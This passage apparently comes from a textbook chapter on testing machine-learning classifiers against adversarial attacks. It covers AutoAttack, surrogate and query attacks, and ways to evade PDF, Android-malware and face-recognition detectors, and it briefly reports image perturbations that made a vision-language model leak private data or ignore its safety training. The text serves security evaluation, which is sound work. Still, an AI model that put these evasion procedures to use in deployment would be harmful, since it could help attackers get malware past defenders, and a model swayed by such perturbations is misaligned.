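| Auto-PGD with DLR | Maximum confidence, one wrong label at a time | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels |
| FAB | Minimum norm, one wrong label at a time | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels |
| Square Attack | Random changes, judged only by the network's scores | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of the iterations and later ones at shorter intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the permitted region and the smaller later ones refine the result. Auto-PGD leaves the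 evaluator only the number of iterations to choose, and AutoAttack fixes that too. FAB and Square Attack have few settings, and Croce and Hein kept the same values for all networks and data sets.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network survives all four attacks. The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four of the CIFAR-10 networks tested, when attacks can change each colour value by at most about 8/255.

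| Network | Designers' own figure | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| B | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| C | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| D | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On network A, the members gave nearly the same result. An evaluator who tested network B with only the cross-entropy version would have judged it highly robust, although it had no robustness. On network D, FAB failed on every image and the attack that uses no gradients did best, which suggests that the gradients were misleading.

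Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for that one it came within 0.03 percentage points of a result that had taken 180 restarts. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. One MNIST network's robust accuracy fell from the published 64.25% to 0%. Several defences presented as the best available were clearly weaker than a 2018 network simply trained on PGD examples.

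They also tested nine cases in which the network adds randomness to its answers, and AutoAttack lowered the published figure in all nine, by more than 10 points in seven. For these networks, Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein left FAB out because it returns images on or very near the boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. This problem supports Biggio and Roli's preference for examples that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

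The re-evaluation shows that the original tests were too weak, but not that the remaining robustness is real, because a stronger attack might lower the figures again. Croce and Hein therefore offer AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and writes an answer. It has no fixed list of labels, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as an error and which loss the attack should increase. It also doesn't directly output the class scores that AutoAttack needs.

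Fox and colleagues published a test of two vision-language models in December 2025. Both had freely available weights, which allowed a white-box attack. LLaVA-1.5-13B feeds the output of an image network into a language model through a simple connecting layer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision uses a more complex connection and was trained on far more data. The test used 500 questions about photographs from VQA v2, a standard collection with answers written by people. An answer counted as correct if it matched one of the human answers, contained it or formed part of it.

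The attack was untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ limit. It changed the picture, but not the question, to raise the model's loss. The number of iterations rose from 5 at the smallest limit to 30 at the largest.

| ε | LLaVA, correct answers | Llama 3.2 Vision, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
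| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% (41.6% without attack in this run) |

Fox and colleagues conclude that both models are vulnerable and that Llama is more robust in relative terms, since it never lost more than 10.4 points, while LLaVA lost up to 36. The vulnerability is clear enough, but the ranking depends on the measure. At an attack strength of 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its previously correct answers and LLaVA lost about 10%. LLaVA also gave more correct answers at every attack strength. Llama's accuracy before the attack is also suspect, because Meta reports 75.2% on the full collection, a difference Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own set-up, such as the format of the prompts.

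The attack also seems to have fallen well short of the worst case. Llama's accuracy rose from 32.4% at 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, which an optimal attack on the same questions could not produce. Fox and colleagues put the sampling error at 3 to 4 points, so chance might explain part of the rise if the questions differed between runs. Chance is a weaker explanation for the last row. At 255/255 the attacker may replace the photograph with any picture, including one chosen to suggest a wrong answer, yet LLaVA answered half the questions correctly. Raising the loss makes an answer less probable, but it may remain the most probable one, or the model may give the same answer in other words. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully explore PGD's settings and that other attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner or AutoAttack, might reveal different weaknesses.

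Earlier targeted attacks did much more damage. Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Luke Bailey and colleagues, who used a version of PGD to make another LLaVA model write an exact message, leak private information or ignore its safety training. With perturbation limits between 1/255 and 64/255, their success rates were above 80%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an evaluator who ran only an untargeted attack could easily miss such failures.

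Meta tested its own Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens pictures and text for harmful content. The test did not require judging free text, because the model only decides whether content is harmful. Fox and colleagues report that PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

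## Attacking a classifier that cannot be inspected

Most of the attacks described so far follow the classifier's own gradient, which the attacker can compute only if she has its weights. An attacker trying to evade a mail provider's spam filter or an online image service rarely has them. She can instead train her own classifier and attack that one, or submit inputs to the real classifier and work from its outputs. An evaluator who simulates both attacks can find out how much protection keeping the weights secret gives.

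### Training a surrogate

Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker with limited knowledge in their 2013 study of PDF detectors. She works in five steps:

1. She collects data similar to the target's training data, in this case malicious and harmless PDF files.
2. If she can query the target, she submits each file and records the label that comes back. Otherwise she uses the true labels.
3. She trains the surrogate on these files and labels.
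4. She attacks the surrogate with a white-box method, such as gradient descent on its score.
5. She submits the result to the target. If it evades the target too, the attack has transferred.

The target's own labels are preferable because the surrogate should reproduce the target's mistakes as well as its correct decisions. In step 4, the attacker has an extra reason to use the density term, which draws the search towards known legitimate files. The surrogate resembles the target most closely where there is plenty of data, so a file that evades the surrogate in an empty region may not evade the target.

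For each target, which was trained on 500 files, Biggio and colleagues trained five surrogates on different random samples of 100 files from the test half of the data and averaged the results. They set the SVM surrogates to penalise training errors heavily so that these would match the target's labels. Without the density term, the attacker's success rate was only slightly lower than with perfect knowledge. The targets had classified almost all of the files correctly, so surrogates trained on the true labels worked about as well as those trained on the target's labels. The attacker could therefore have prepared the attack without querying the target.

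The simulated attacker's 100 files came from the same two collections as the target's training data. A real attacker might have to gather files elsewhere, and may end up with a worse surrogate. An evaluator can check whether this matters by training the surrogate on files from a separate source.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trace the success of a transferred attack to three quantities. Two of them come from a short calculation. A small change to an input raises the target's loss by roughly the sum, over all features, of the change in that feature times the target's slope for it. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of ε moves that distance along the surrogate's gradient, so

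rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖∇J‖ × cos θ.

Here ‖∇J‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between that gradient and the surrogate's. The length limits what any small attack can achieve, whatever surrogate the attacker uses, and cos θ is the fraction of that limit she reaches. With perfect knowledge, the two gradients are the same and cos θ is 1.

A spammer can evade the four-word spam filter, with weights (2.0, 1.5, −1.2, −1.6), using only a rough copy of it. Suppose her surrogate has the weights (1.0, 2.0, −2.0, −0.5). It wrongly ranks "meeting" well above "thesis", but the cosine between the two weight vectors is still 0.84. A change of size 1 chosen using the surrogate therefore lowers the real filter's score by 2.7, compared with 3.2 if she knew the real weights. The message that scored 2.5 drops to −0.2 and gets through. Under an ℓ∞ limit, only the signs of the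 slopes matter, and the surrogate has all four right, so its errors would not weaken her attack.

The calculation describes one small step, but most attacks take many, and those steps can lead up a peak in the surrogate's loss that comes only from the particular samples it was trained on. Such an attack fools that surrogate but may not fool any other classifier. The third quantity is therefore the variability of the surrogate's loss. Demontis and colleagues measure it by training surrogates on different samples of the same kind of data and computing the variance of their losses at the same point.

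All three quantities depend on a model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. Designers reduce complexity by regularisation, for example by penalising large weights. Demontis and colleagues studied six kinds of classifier: linear and RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge regression, neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others with their true labels, and the attacker made no queries. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

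Within each kind of classifier that could be attacked directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and withstood white-box attacks better. It was also the better surrogate, because its loss varied less from one training sample to another. Attacks computed on surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data transferred about as well as the others. The angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients predicted how similar their adversarial examples would be and how close the transferred attack would come to the white-box one.

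The random forests served only as targets because they have no useful gradient. On the digits, small changes computed on other classifiers fooled them easily. For example, one tree labelled an image by checking whether a single pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Demontis and colleagues repeated the study on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features, and at most 30. The main findings held, but the forests were much more robust, because an attack that changes so few features seldom affects every tree.

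An evaluator should therefore include strongly regularised surrogates and maximum-confidence attacks, since examples that barely cross the surrogate's boundary may not cross the target's. The limit on changes must be large enough to allow this, because examples computed on simple surrogates usually need larger changes than those computed on complex ones. An evaluator who has the target's weights can also compare its gradients with the surrogate's, which is much faster than running an attack.

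These experiments used two-class problems and small models, but networks trained to resist attacks show a similar pattern. The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training, in which it learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks computed on adversarially trained image networks transfer better than attacks computed on ordinary ones. They call this a paradox, but it is less surprising given the study of digits, where the classifiers that were harder to attack were also the better surrogates. A company that publishes a robust network may therefore be giving attackers a good surrogate.

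### Transfer between image networks in 2026

Transfer rates depend heavily on the attack used. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate, and all could change each colour value by up to 16/255 of its range. The researchers used 1,000 images and targeted twelve other networks, five of which had defences. One target, the vision transformer ViT, processes an image as a sequence of patches and is built very differently from ResNet-50.

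The table gives the percentage of images misclassified under four of the attacks, none of which targeted a particular wrong label. The published averages include ResNet-50, so we recalculated them without it.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ViT | Adversarially trained network | Average of 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
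| MEF | 99.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 90.4 |

I-FGSM is PGD without the random start. MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. MEF searches for images around which the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction, and OPS combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image. Like Demontis and colleagues' simple surrogates, the last three methods make the attack depend less on the peculiarities of one model. All four methods fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, so their success on it doesn't predict how well they transfer to other models.

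The adversarially trained network's figures count every misclassified image, including any that it would have got wrong without an attack. This may be why even the weakest attack reaches about 40%.

Attackers who need one particular wrong label succeed much less often, so an evaluator who reports only targeted transfer could make almost any network look safe. The best targeted attack succeeded 56.6% of the time on average, even with the surrogate included. Against the adversarially trained network, OPS succeeded 45.2% of the time, while none of the other attacks exceeded 0.3%.

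Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks did worse than older ones their inventors had not compared them with, so publication date is a poor basis for choosing an attack. They recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, because a real attacker has to submit a file, and saving rounds the pixel values.

### Attacks that use confidence scores

A query attack needs no surrogate. If the classifier returns its scores, the attacker could measure the gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn and seeing how the scores change. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take more than 150,000 queries. Early attacks estimated the gradient more roughly, using random directions, but still needed many queries.

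Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes as its only member that works without gradients, does not estimate the gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search, which tries a change and keeps it if it helps. For an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by ε at random in each stripe.
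2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square should be ε above or ε below the original image.
3. Submit the changed image. If the margin, the correct label's lead over its closest rival, has fallen, keep the square. Otherwise undo it.
4. Stop if the margin is below 0 or the queries have run out. If not, return to step 2.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. If the first ones cover 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, they are 50 pixels wide, and they shrink to 3 pixels wide by the last stage of a 10,000-iteration run. Large squares make quick progress early on, before smaller ones make finer corrections. Successful ℓ∞ attacks usually end with values at the edge of their permitted range, so Square Attack keeps every value there, except in pixels that are already close to black or white. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Square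 Attack needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ attack.

### Attacks that use labels only

Many services return only a label. Almost every small change to an image then leaves the answer the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it. Close to the boundary between two labels, however, a tiny change can flip the answer, and the direction of the change shows which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, build a minimum-norm attack on this:

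1. Start from an image that the classifier gets wrong, for example the original with a great deal of random noise.
2. Find the boundary on the straight line from this image to the original. Query the midpoint, keep the half of the line on which the label changes, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
3. From the boundary, submit many copies with tiny random changes. Add up the changes that produce a wrong label and subtract those that produce the correct one. The total points roughly away from the correct label's region.
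4. Move in that direction, shortening the step until the image is still misclassified, and return to step 2.

Each round should end closer to the original image. Suppose an image has two features and the boundary faces the direction (0.8, 0.6). To estimate this direction, the attacker tries four changes, in the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6), (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). The classifier mislabels the image after each of the first two changes and labels it correctly after each of the last two. Adding the first two directions and subtracting the others gives (2.8, 0.4), which is 29 degrees from the true direction. More queries would usually bring the estimate closer.

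An earlier method, the Boundary Attack, also moved along the boundary by trying random changes, but it discarded those that restored the correct label. HopSkipJump uses those changes too, because they reveal just as much about where the boundary lies. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, HopSkipJump did better than the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries against several defences on MNIST.

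An attacker needs many more queries when the classifier doesn't return scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks take dozens of queries to produce an adversarial example, while label-only attacks take thousands. Both figures are only orders of magnitude.

### What limits on queries change

A service that stops showing scores therefore forces an attacker to make many more queries, but it doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Query limits also hinder the attacker without removing them, and how much they help depends on the limit and on how many queries the attack needs. When Chen and colleagues wrote in 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, an attack of 5,000 queries takes under three minutes. A limit of 100 a day would stretch it to 50 days, unless the attacker could open more accounts. The thief with 200 stolen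 cards can keep trying payments until 600 have been declined. About half of HopSkipJump's queries near the boundary would be declined, so she could make roughly 1,200 of them, and each approved one would be a real purchase.

The service can also look for the attack itself. Chen and colleagues point out that it may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. Square Attack and HopSkipJump both submit the same picture repeatedly with small changes, so this monitoring could detect them. An evaluator who wants to rely on the monitoring should include it in the simulation and let the attacker spread her queries over time and across accounts.

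Neither measure does much to stop an attacker who uses a surrogate. The attacker in the PDF study needed at most 100 queries to label her data, each for a different, ordinary file, and she did almost as well without any queries.

### Choosing a test and reporting the result

The evaluator should choose the attack according to the question.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can someone prepare an attack without querying the classifier? | Transfer from several surrogates, trained on data an outsider could collect |
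| Can a user of the service evade it? | A query attack using the answers the service actually gives, within its query limit |
| Does it help to hide the scores? | Score-based and label-only attacks with the same attack strength and query budget |
| Does it help to keep the weights secret? | The strongest of the attacks above, compared with a white-box attack |

If the service returns scores, a score-based attack is the natural choice. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes these attacks as generally stronger and harder to defend against than label-only ones. An attacker may also combine methods, such as by starting a query attack from a transferred image that almost fooled the classifier.

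The result of a query attack means little unless the evaluator states its two limits, the attack strength and the query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as failed if it uses up its queries without finding an adversarial example within the permitted change. It also notes that one iteration may take several queries, so the number of iterations can't stand in for the number of queries. The most informative way to report results is to plot robust accuracy against the number of queries at a fixed attack strength. The query budget should also include any queries used to label a surrogate's training data.

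The average number of queries per successful attack can be misleading on its own. Suppose attacks on five images take 50, 100, 150, 2,000 and 2,700 queries, an average of 1,000. The owner then adds a defence that makes the last two attacks fail and leaves the others unchanged. The average over successful attacks falls to 100, which makes the classifier look ten times easier to fool even though fewer attacks succeed.

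A low transfer rate is weak evidence of security, because another attack or surrogate may transfer better. In Wang and colleagues' tests against ViT, I-FGSM succeeded 7.5% of the time, while OPS reached 90.6% with the same surrogate. MI-FGSM's success rate against ViT rose from 14.5% to 32.2% when the attacker used four convolutional networks together as surrogates instead of ResNet-50 alone.

Even a transfer rate that really is low may be enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which input gets through. If each of her images has a 7.5% chance of succeeding and the outcomes are independent, at least one of 20 will succeed 79% of the time. A high transfer rate shows that the classifier is vulnerable, because the evaluator then has adversarial examples that fool it. When the rate is low, the evaluator should report which surrogates and attacks produced it, and also attack the classifier directly,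 since its owner can supply the weights that an outsider lacks.

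## Attacks that must leave a working file, message or object

An attacker must submit an actual file to a malware detector, and that file must get past the detector and still do its damage on the victim's computer. An attack that only computes new feature values can end with values that no file has, or that only a broken file has. Most other kinds of input raise the same problem, but images don't, because any list of pixel values is already an image.

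Researchers call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space, and the set of real files, messages or objects the problem space. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues worked out what an attack in the problem space has to achieve and how it relates to an attack in the feature space.

### Why it is hard to get from features back to a file

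A detector uses a mapping φ to turn an object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). The attacker needs the reverse, an object whose features match a vector that evades the detector. Usually φ has no inverse, because several objects can share one vector and many vectors correspond to no object. If φ is differentiable, as in an image network, the attacker can compute gradients with respect to the object itself and use them to modify it. For software, φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable.

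Even when an attacker can change the feature she wants, other features may change with it. Suppose a PDF detector counts a document's fonts and objects (the pieces that make up a PDF), measures its size in kilobytes, and computes

g = 1.0 − 0.5 × fonts + 0.02 × objects + 0.01 × size.

A 40 kB malicious file with 20 objects and no fonts scores 1.8, so the detector blocks it. If the attacker could edit the feature vector directly, raising the font count to four would bring the score below 0. In a real file, however, each font also adds three objects and 10 kB.

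| | Fonts | Objects | Size (kB) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0 | 20 | 40 | 1.80 |
| Vector the attacker wants | 4 | 20 | 40 | −0.20 |
| Real file with four fonts | 4 | 32 | 80 | 0.44 |
| Real file with six fonts | 6 | 38 | 100 | −0.24 |

Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned changes, here in objects and size, side-effect features. In this example they force the attacker to add six fonts instead of four. If the mail server rejected attachments over 90 kB, she could add only five, and the detector would still block the file. Side effects can also help an attacker, as they would here if the detector gave larger files lower scores.

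### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing a problem-space attack should specify:

- **Available transformations:** the changes the attacker can make automatically. She may, for example, be able to add code to a program but not remove any.
- **Preserved semantics:** what the altered object must still do. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so the definition uses a set of tests that both versions must pass.
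- **Plausibility:** whether the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often takes human judges.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the attack survives what the system does to an input by other means than machine learning, such as compressing an image or deleting unused code from a program.

Formally, the last condition requires that preprocessing not change the altered object at all. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since a photograph may change slightly under compression and still fool the classifier.

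For a two-class detector, the attacker then looks for a sequence of changes T that meets all four conditions and minimises

g(φ(T(z))), where φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η.

δ* is the change that a feature-space attack would make, and η is the vector of side effects. In the PDF example with four fonts, δ* is (4, 0, 0) and η is (0, 12, 40). Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to the projection step in gradient descent. The feature-space attack may produce a point outside the region of real files, and the attacker must use a point inside it instead. A real file can therefore never score lower than the best vector, provided the search for that vector allowed every change that a real attacker could make.

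They also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists under the same feature constraints. The existence of a feature-space attack, they show, guarantees that a problem-space attack exists if the attacker can produce a valid object for every vector those constraints permit. She can do this with images, where she controls each pixel separately, but rarely with software.

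By the first theorem, if no permitted vector evades the detector, no file will either. Evaluators can rely on this only if their search doesn't miss an evasive vector and their constraints allow every change an attacker could make. The constraints in the 2013 PDF study were too strict, because they let the attacker only add keywords, and later work showed that attackers can remove content too.

### PDF files that keep their exploits

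Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate with real files. PDFrate computed 202 features by searching a file's raw bytes for text patterns, and its designers had publicly described 135 of those features. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of the 135 to any value and increase another 33. They inserted text into a part of the file that PDFrate searched but PDF readers skipped, which left the document and its exploit unchanged.

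The attacks altered 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, 97 of which had originally scored 100%. Afterwards, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the method and on what the attacker knew. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed as harmless in every setting except the one where the least informed attacker imitated harmless files.

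In the run where the vector specified a negative file size, the finished file had 26,782 bytes. The vector also specified an author's name of length 0 containing two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The name in the file was 11 characters long.

This attack is vulnerable to preprocessing. Šrndić and Laskov concede that the inserted text is trivial to find for anyone who knows what to look for. To check that the altered files were still malicious, they submitted them to Wepawet, an online analysis service, which reported that the exploits still worked. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, found such a check too weak for their own attack, because Wepawet could recognise malicious code without confirming that it ran in a PDF reader.

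Xu and colleagues searched directly among files instead of starting from a vector. Their program makes copies of a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or replaces objects in each. A sandbox (a sealed-off virtual machine) opens every copy in Adobe's reader and records which internet addresses the copy tries to contact. The program discards copies that no longer behave like the original, keeps those the detector scores as least malicious, and changes them again, for up to 20 generations of 48 files. It uses the detector's scores but not its gradients.

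They ran the search on 500 files against two detectors, a copy of PDFrate and the nonlinear SVM that had withstood Šrndić and Laskov's own attack in 2013. The search found a working, undetected version of every file for both detectors. On one desktop computer, it averaged 16 minutes per file against PDFrate and 5 minutes against the SVM, with most of that time spent in the sandbox.

The detectors were easy to evade because many of their features reflected the habits of malware authors, not anything an exploit needs. For example, most malicious PDFs in the training data contained no fonts because their authors had not bothered to include any text. In one case, inserting harmless pages changed 25 of PDFrate's features, including the number of fonts, which rose from 0 to 70. The score fell from 99.8% to 43%. Most of these changes were side effects of adding pages, and most helped the attacker.

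Of the 2,859 files that evaded the SVM, only 761 did so through additions alone. The rest involved removing features, which earlier studies had assumed would break the exploit.

The 500 files were less than 5% of the collection that Xu and colleagues started from. They lost most of the others because the sandbox detected no network activity, which reflects the sandbox's limits more than the malware's behaviour. The perfect result against the SVM came from attack software that computed the detector's features wrongly, as Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) reported in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. After they fixed the error, the SVM withstood the search on 16% of the files in their own test. That is still a poor result, but the error shows why an evaluator should extract features from the finished files with the detector's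 own code.

### Android apps by the thousand

Pierazzi and colleagues designed an attack on Android malware detectors to meet all four of their conditions. It copies pieces of harmless apps into a malicious one, along with the code those pieces depend on. The copied code never runs, so the malware behaves as before. The attack hides this from automatic clean-up tools, which would otherwise delete the code. The attacker has perfect knowledge of the detector.

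They tested two detectors on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. DREBIN is a linear SVM whose features record whether an app contains certain components. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN with more even weights, which forces an attacker to change more features. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the malicious test apps and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. The attack got all of these past the detector that had caught them, except those the modification software failed to process. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify, and none took more than about 33 minutes.

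The 100% success rate leaves out the failures, which Pierazzi and colleagues attribute to bugs in the research software they used. Leaving them out is reasonable when testing whether the detector can resist a well-made attack, but a criminal using the same software would lose those apps. They also checked behaviour fairly lightly, by installing and starting each altered app on an emulator, and otherwise relied on the added code never running. The attack might therefore not fool a detector that watches programs run, and they aimed it only at detectors that inspect the code without running it.

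### Glasses that fool a face recogniser

When the input is a physical object, the attacker controls the object but not the picture of it. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. Pierazzi and colleagues use this study to show that their four conditions also apply outside software:

| Condition | Printed glasses |
|---|---|
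| Available transformations | Only colours that a printer can reproduce, in a pattern that still works when the head turns |
| Preserved semantics | Other people can still recognise the wearer, unlike someone in a full mask |
| Plausibility | Smooth colour transitions, so that the frames pass for ordinary glasses |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Not achieved for particular lighting or distances from the camera |

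An attacker who prints a pattern on glasses frames can use gradients, because the network's features depend smoothly on the pixels. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack also has no side effects, because she can choose the colour of each point on the frames separately. However, the camera never captures exactly what she printed. An evaluator who adds the pattern to a stored photograph leaves out the changes in lighting and distance that made the glasses fail. Similarly, physical fake fingerprints were less effective than simulated perfect ones.

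### Do tests on vectors predict results on real objects?

A feature-space attack can overestimate or underestimate a classifier's security against problem-space attacks. Evaluators may want to use one as a substitute because problem-space attacks take a lot of work to build and run.

PDFrate's designers had simulated an attacker who overwrites the detector's most important features with values typical of harmless files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated this attack on feature vectors, and it badly damaged the detector's accuracy. They then tried to make real files with the same features, but these had almost no effect on accuracy. They could modify only 5 of the 10 features chosen for the attack, and each change disturbed other features. The test on vectors therefore made PDFrate look less secure against this attack than it was.

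Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features leads to the opposite error for Sec-SVM, overestimating its security. Sec-SVM forces an attacker to change more features, which a feature-space test counts as extra security. But each piece of code copied from a harmless app brings many features with it, so the additional changes take little extra effort. The apps altered to evade Sec-SVM had overall statistics similar to those of the apps altered to evade DREBIN.

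Tong and colleagues tested whether training a detector on vectors from feature-space attacks protects it from attacks with real files. They attacked each PDF detector in the feature space, added the resulting vectors to its training data, retrained it, and repeated the process. They then ran Xu and colleagues' search on 100 malicious files. For comparison, they trained a second version of each detector on the real files that the search produced. The table shows the share of files on which the search failed.

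| Detector | No special training | Trained on vectors | Trained on real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, the SVM that Xu and colleagues attacked | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, its successor | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| SVM with PDFrate's features | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Training on vectors was enough for the detector that uses PDFrate's features, which describe a file's content and metadata, but not for SL2013 and Hidost, whose features describe how the file's objects are linked. A fourth detector, which recorded only whether each of PDFrate's features was zero, completely resisted the search without special training. Tong and colleagues call this one of their great surprises.

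This training experiment also matters for testing. The retraining stops when the vector attack finds nothing new or reaches a fixed number of rounds, so the retrained SL2013 would probably have done well in a test with the same attack. Yet the search still got 38 of 100 working files past it.

Tong and colleagues reduced the gap by making the feature-space attack more realistic. They used an automatic procedure to find conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the exploit, and identified 8 among SL2013's 6,087. When they barred the simulated attacker from changing these features, the share of files on which the search failed rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013. The same method raised it from 70% to 100% for Hidost. A few accurate constraints closed most of the gap, even though the attack still ran on feature vectors. When they instead barred changes only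 to features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, the search failed on every file against SL2013 but on only 53% against Hidost.

Real files from a single attack can also mislead. Tong and colleagues tested the detectors trained on Xu and colleagues' files against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features. In most cases these detectors caught none of MalGAN's samples, whereas the detectors trained on vectors with conserved features caught all of them. MalGAN's samples were vectors, not files, but Tong and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily build the matching files. Šrndić and Laskov found a similar problem with PDFrate. Adding examples of an expected attack to its training data protected it from that attack, but its accuracy against a different one fell below 10%.

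The same question has different answers in other fields. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared realistic attacks with faster, unrealistic ones in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They tested classifiers of text, botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers) and Windows malware. On the malware classifier, an unconstrained PGD attack took 0.002 seconds per example, while an attack that altered the actual program took 45.3 seconds. On text, the realistic attacks took only about four to five times as long as the unrealistic one.

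Training on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take less compute to generate than realistic ones, protected the botnet detector well. It gave the text classifiers limited protection and the malware detector none, and using more of these examples didn't help. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing how the unrealistic and realistic attacks move an input. They measure the angle between the two changes, and how far each attack goes relative to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. For malware, the unrealistic attack moved inputs in a different direction and not nearly as far. For botnet traffic, the two attacks moved inputs in similar ways.

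The botnet result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "realistic" attack also edited feature vectors. It respected the constraints of network traffic but didn't produce any traffic. The result shows that ignoring those constraints in training did little harm, but it doesn't show how well either method predicts an attack with real packets.

An evaluator can make the same comparison on a small scale before relying on the easier vector attack. She could build a few dozen working files with a realistic attack and check whether the vector attack changes the same features by similar amounts. If it doesn't, she has little reason to trust its results on thousands of other files.

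### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Real attackers seem to use simpler methods than most of those described so far. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who found the cropped and blurred phishing images, called their paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to make an adversarial example.

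*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that the same holds for network intrusion. Outsiders can't read such a detector's gradients, and it isn't designed to answer their queries. The features of network traffic also constrain one another tightly. The paper therefore concludes that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical attack, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks aren't worthwhile. This conclusion may be biased, since the paper proposes doing without such a defence.

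Malware authors often try to evade detection by attacking the software around the classifier. When Xu and colleagues unpacked and rebuilt their PDF samples, 19 turned out to be duplicates that had looked different only because of how the files were written. They took this as a clear sign that malware authors had tried to confuse the PDF parsers that malware detectors use. Malware authors also disguise their code, a practice so closely associated with malware that, according to Pierazzi and colleagues, antivirus companies often label a program malicious for that alone. An evaluator who tests only the classifier, using features extracted from well-formed files, would miss both kinds of trick.

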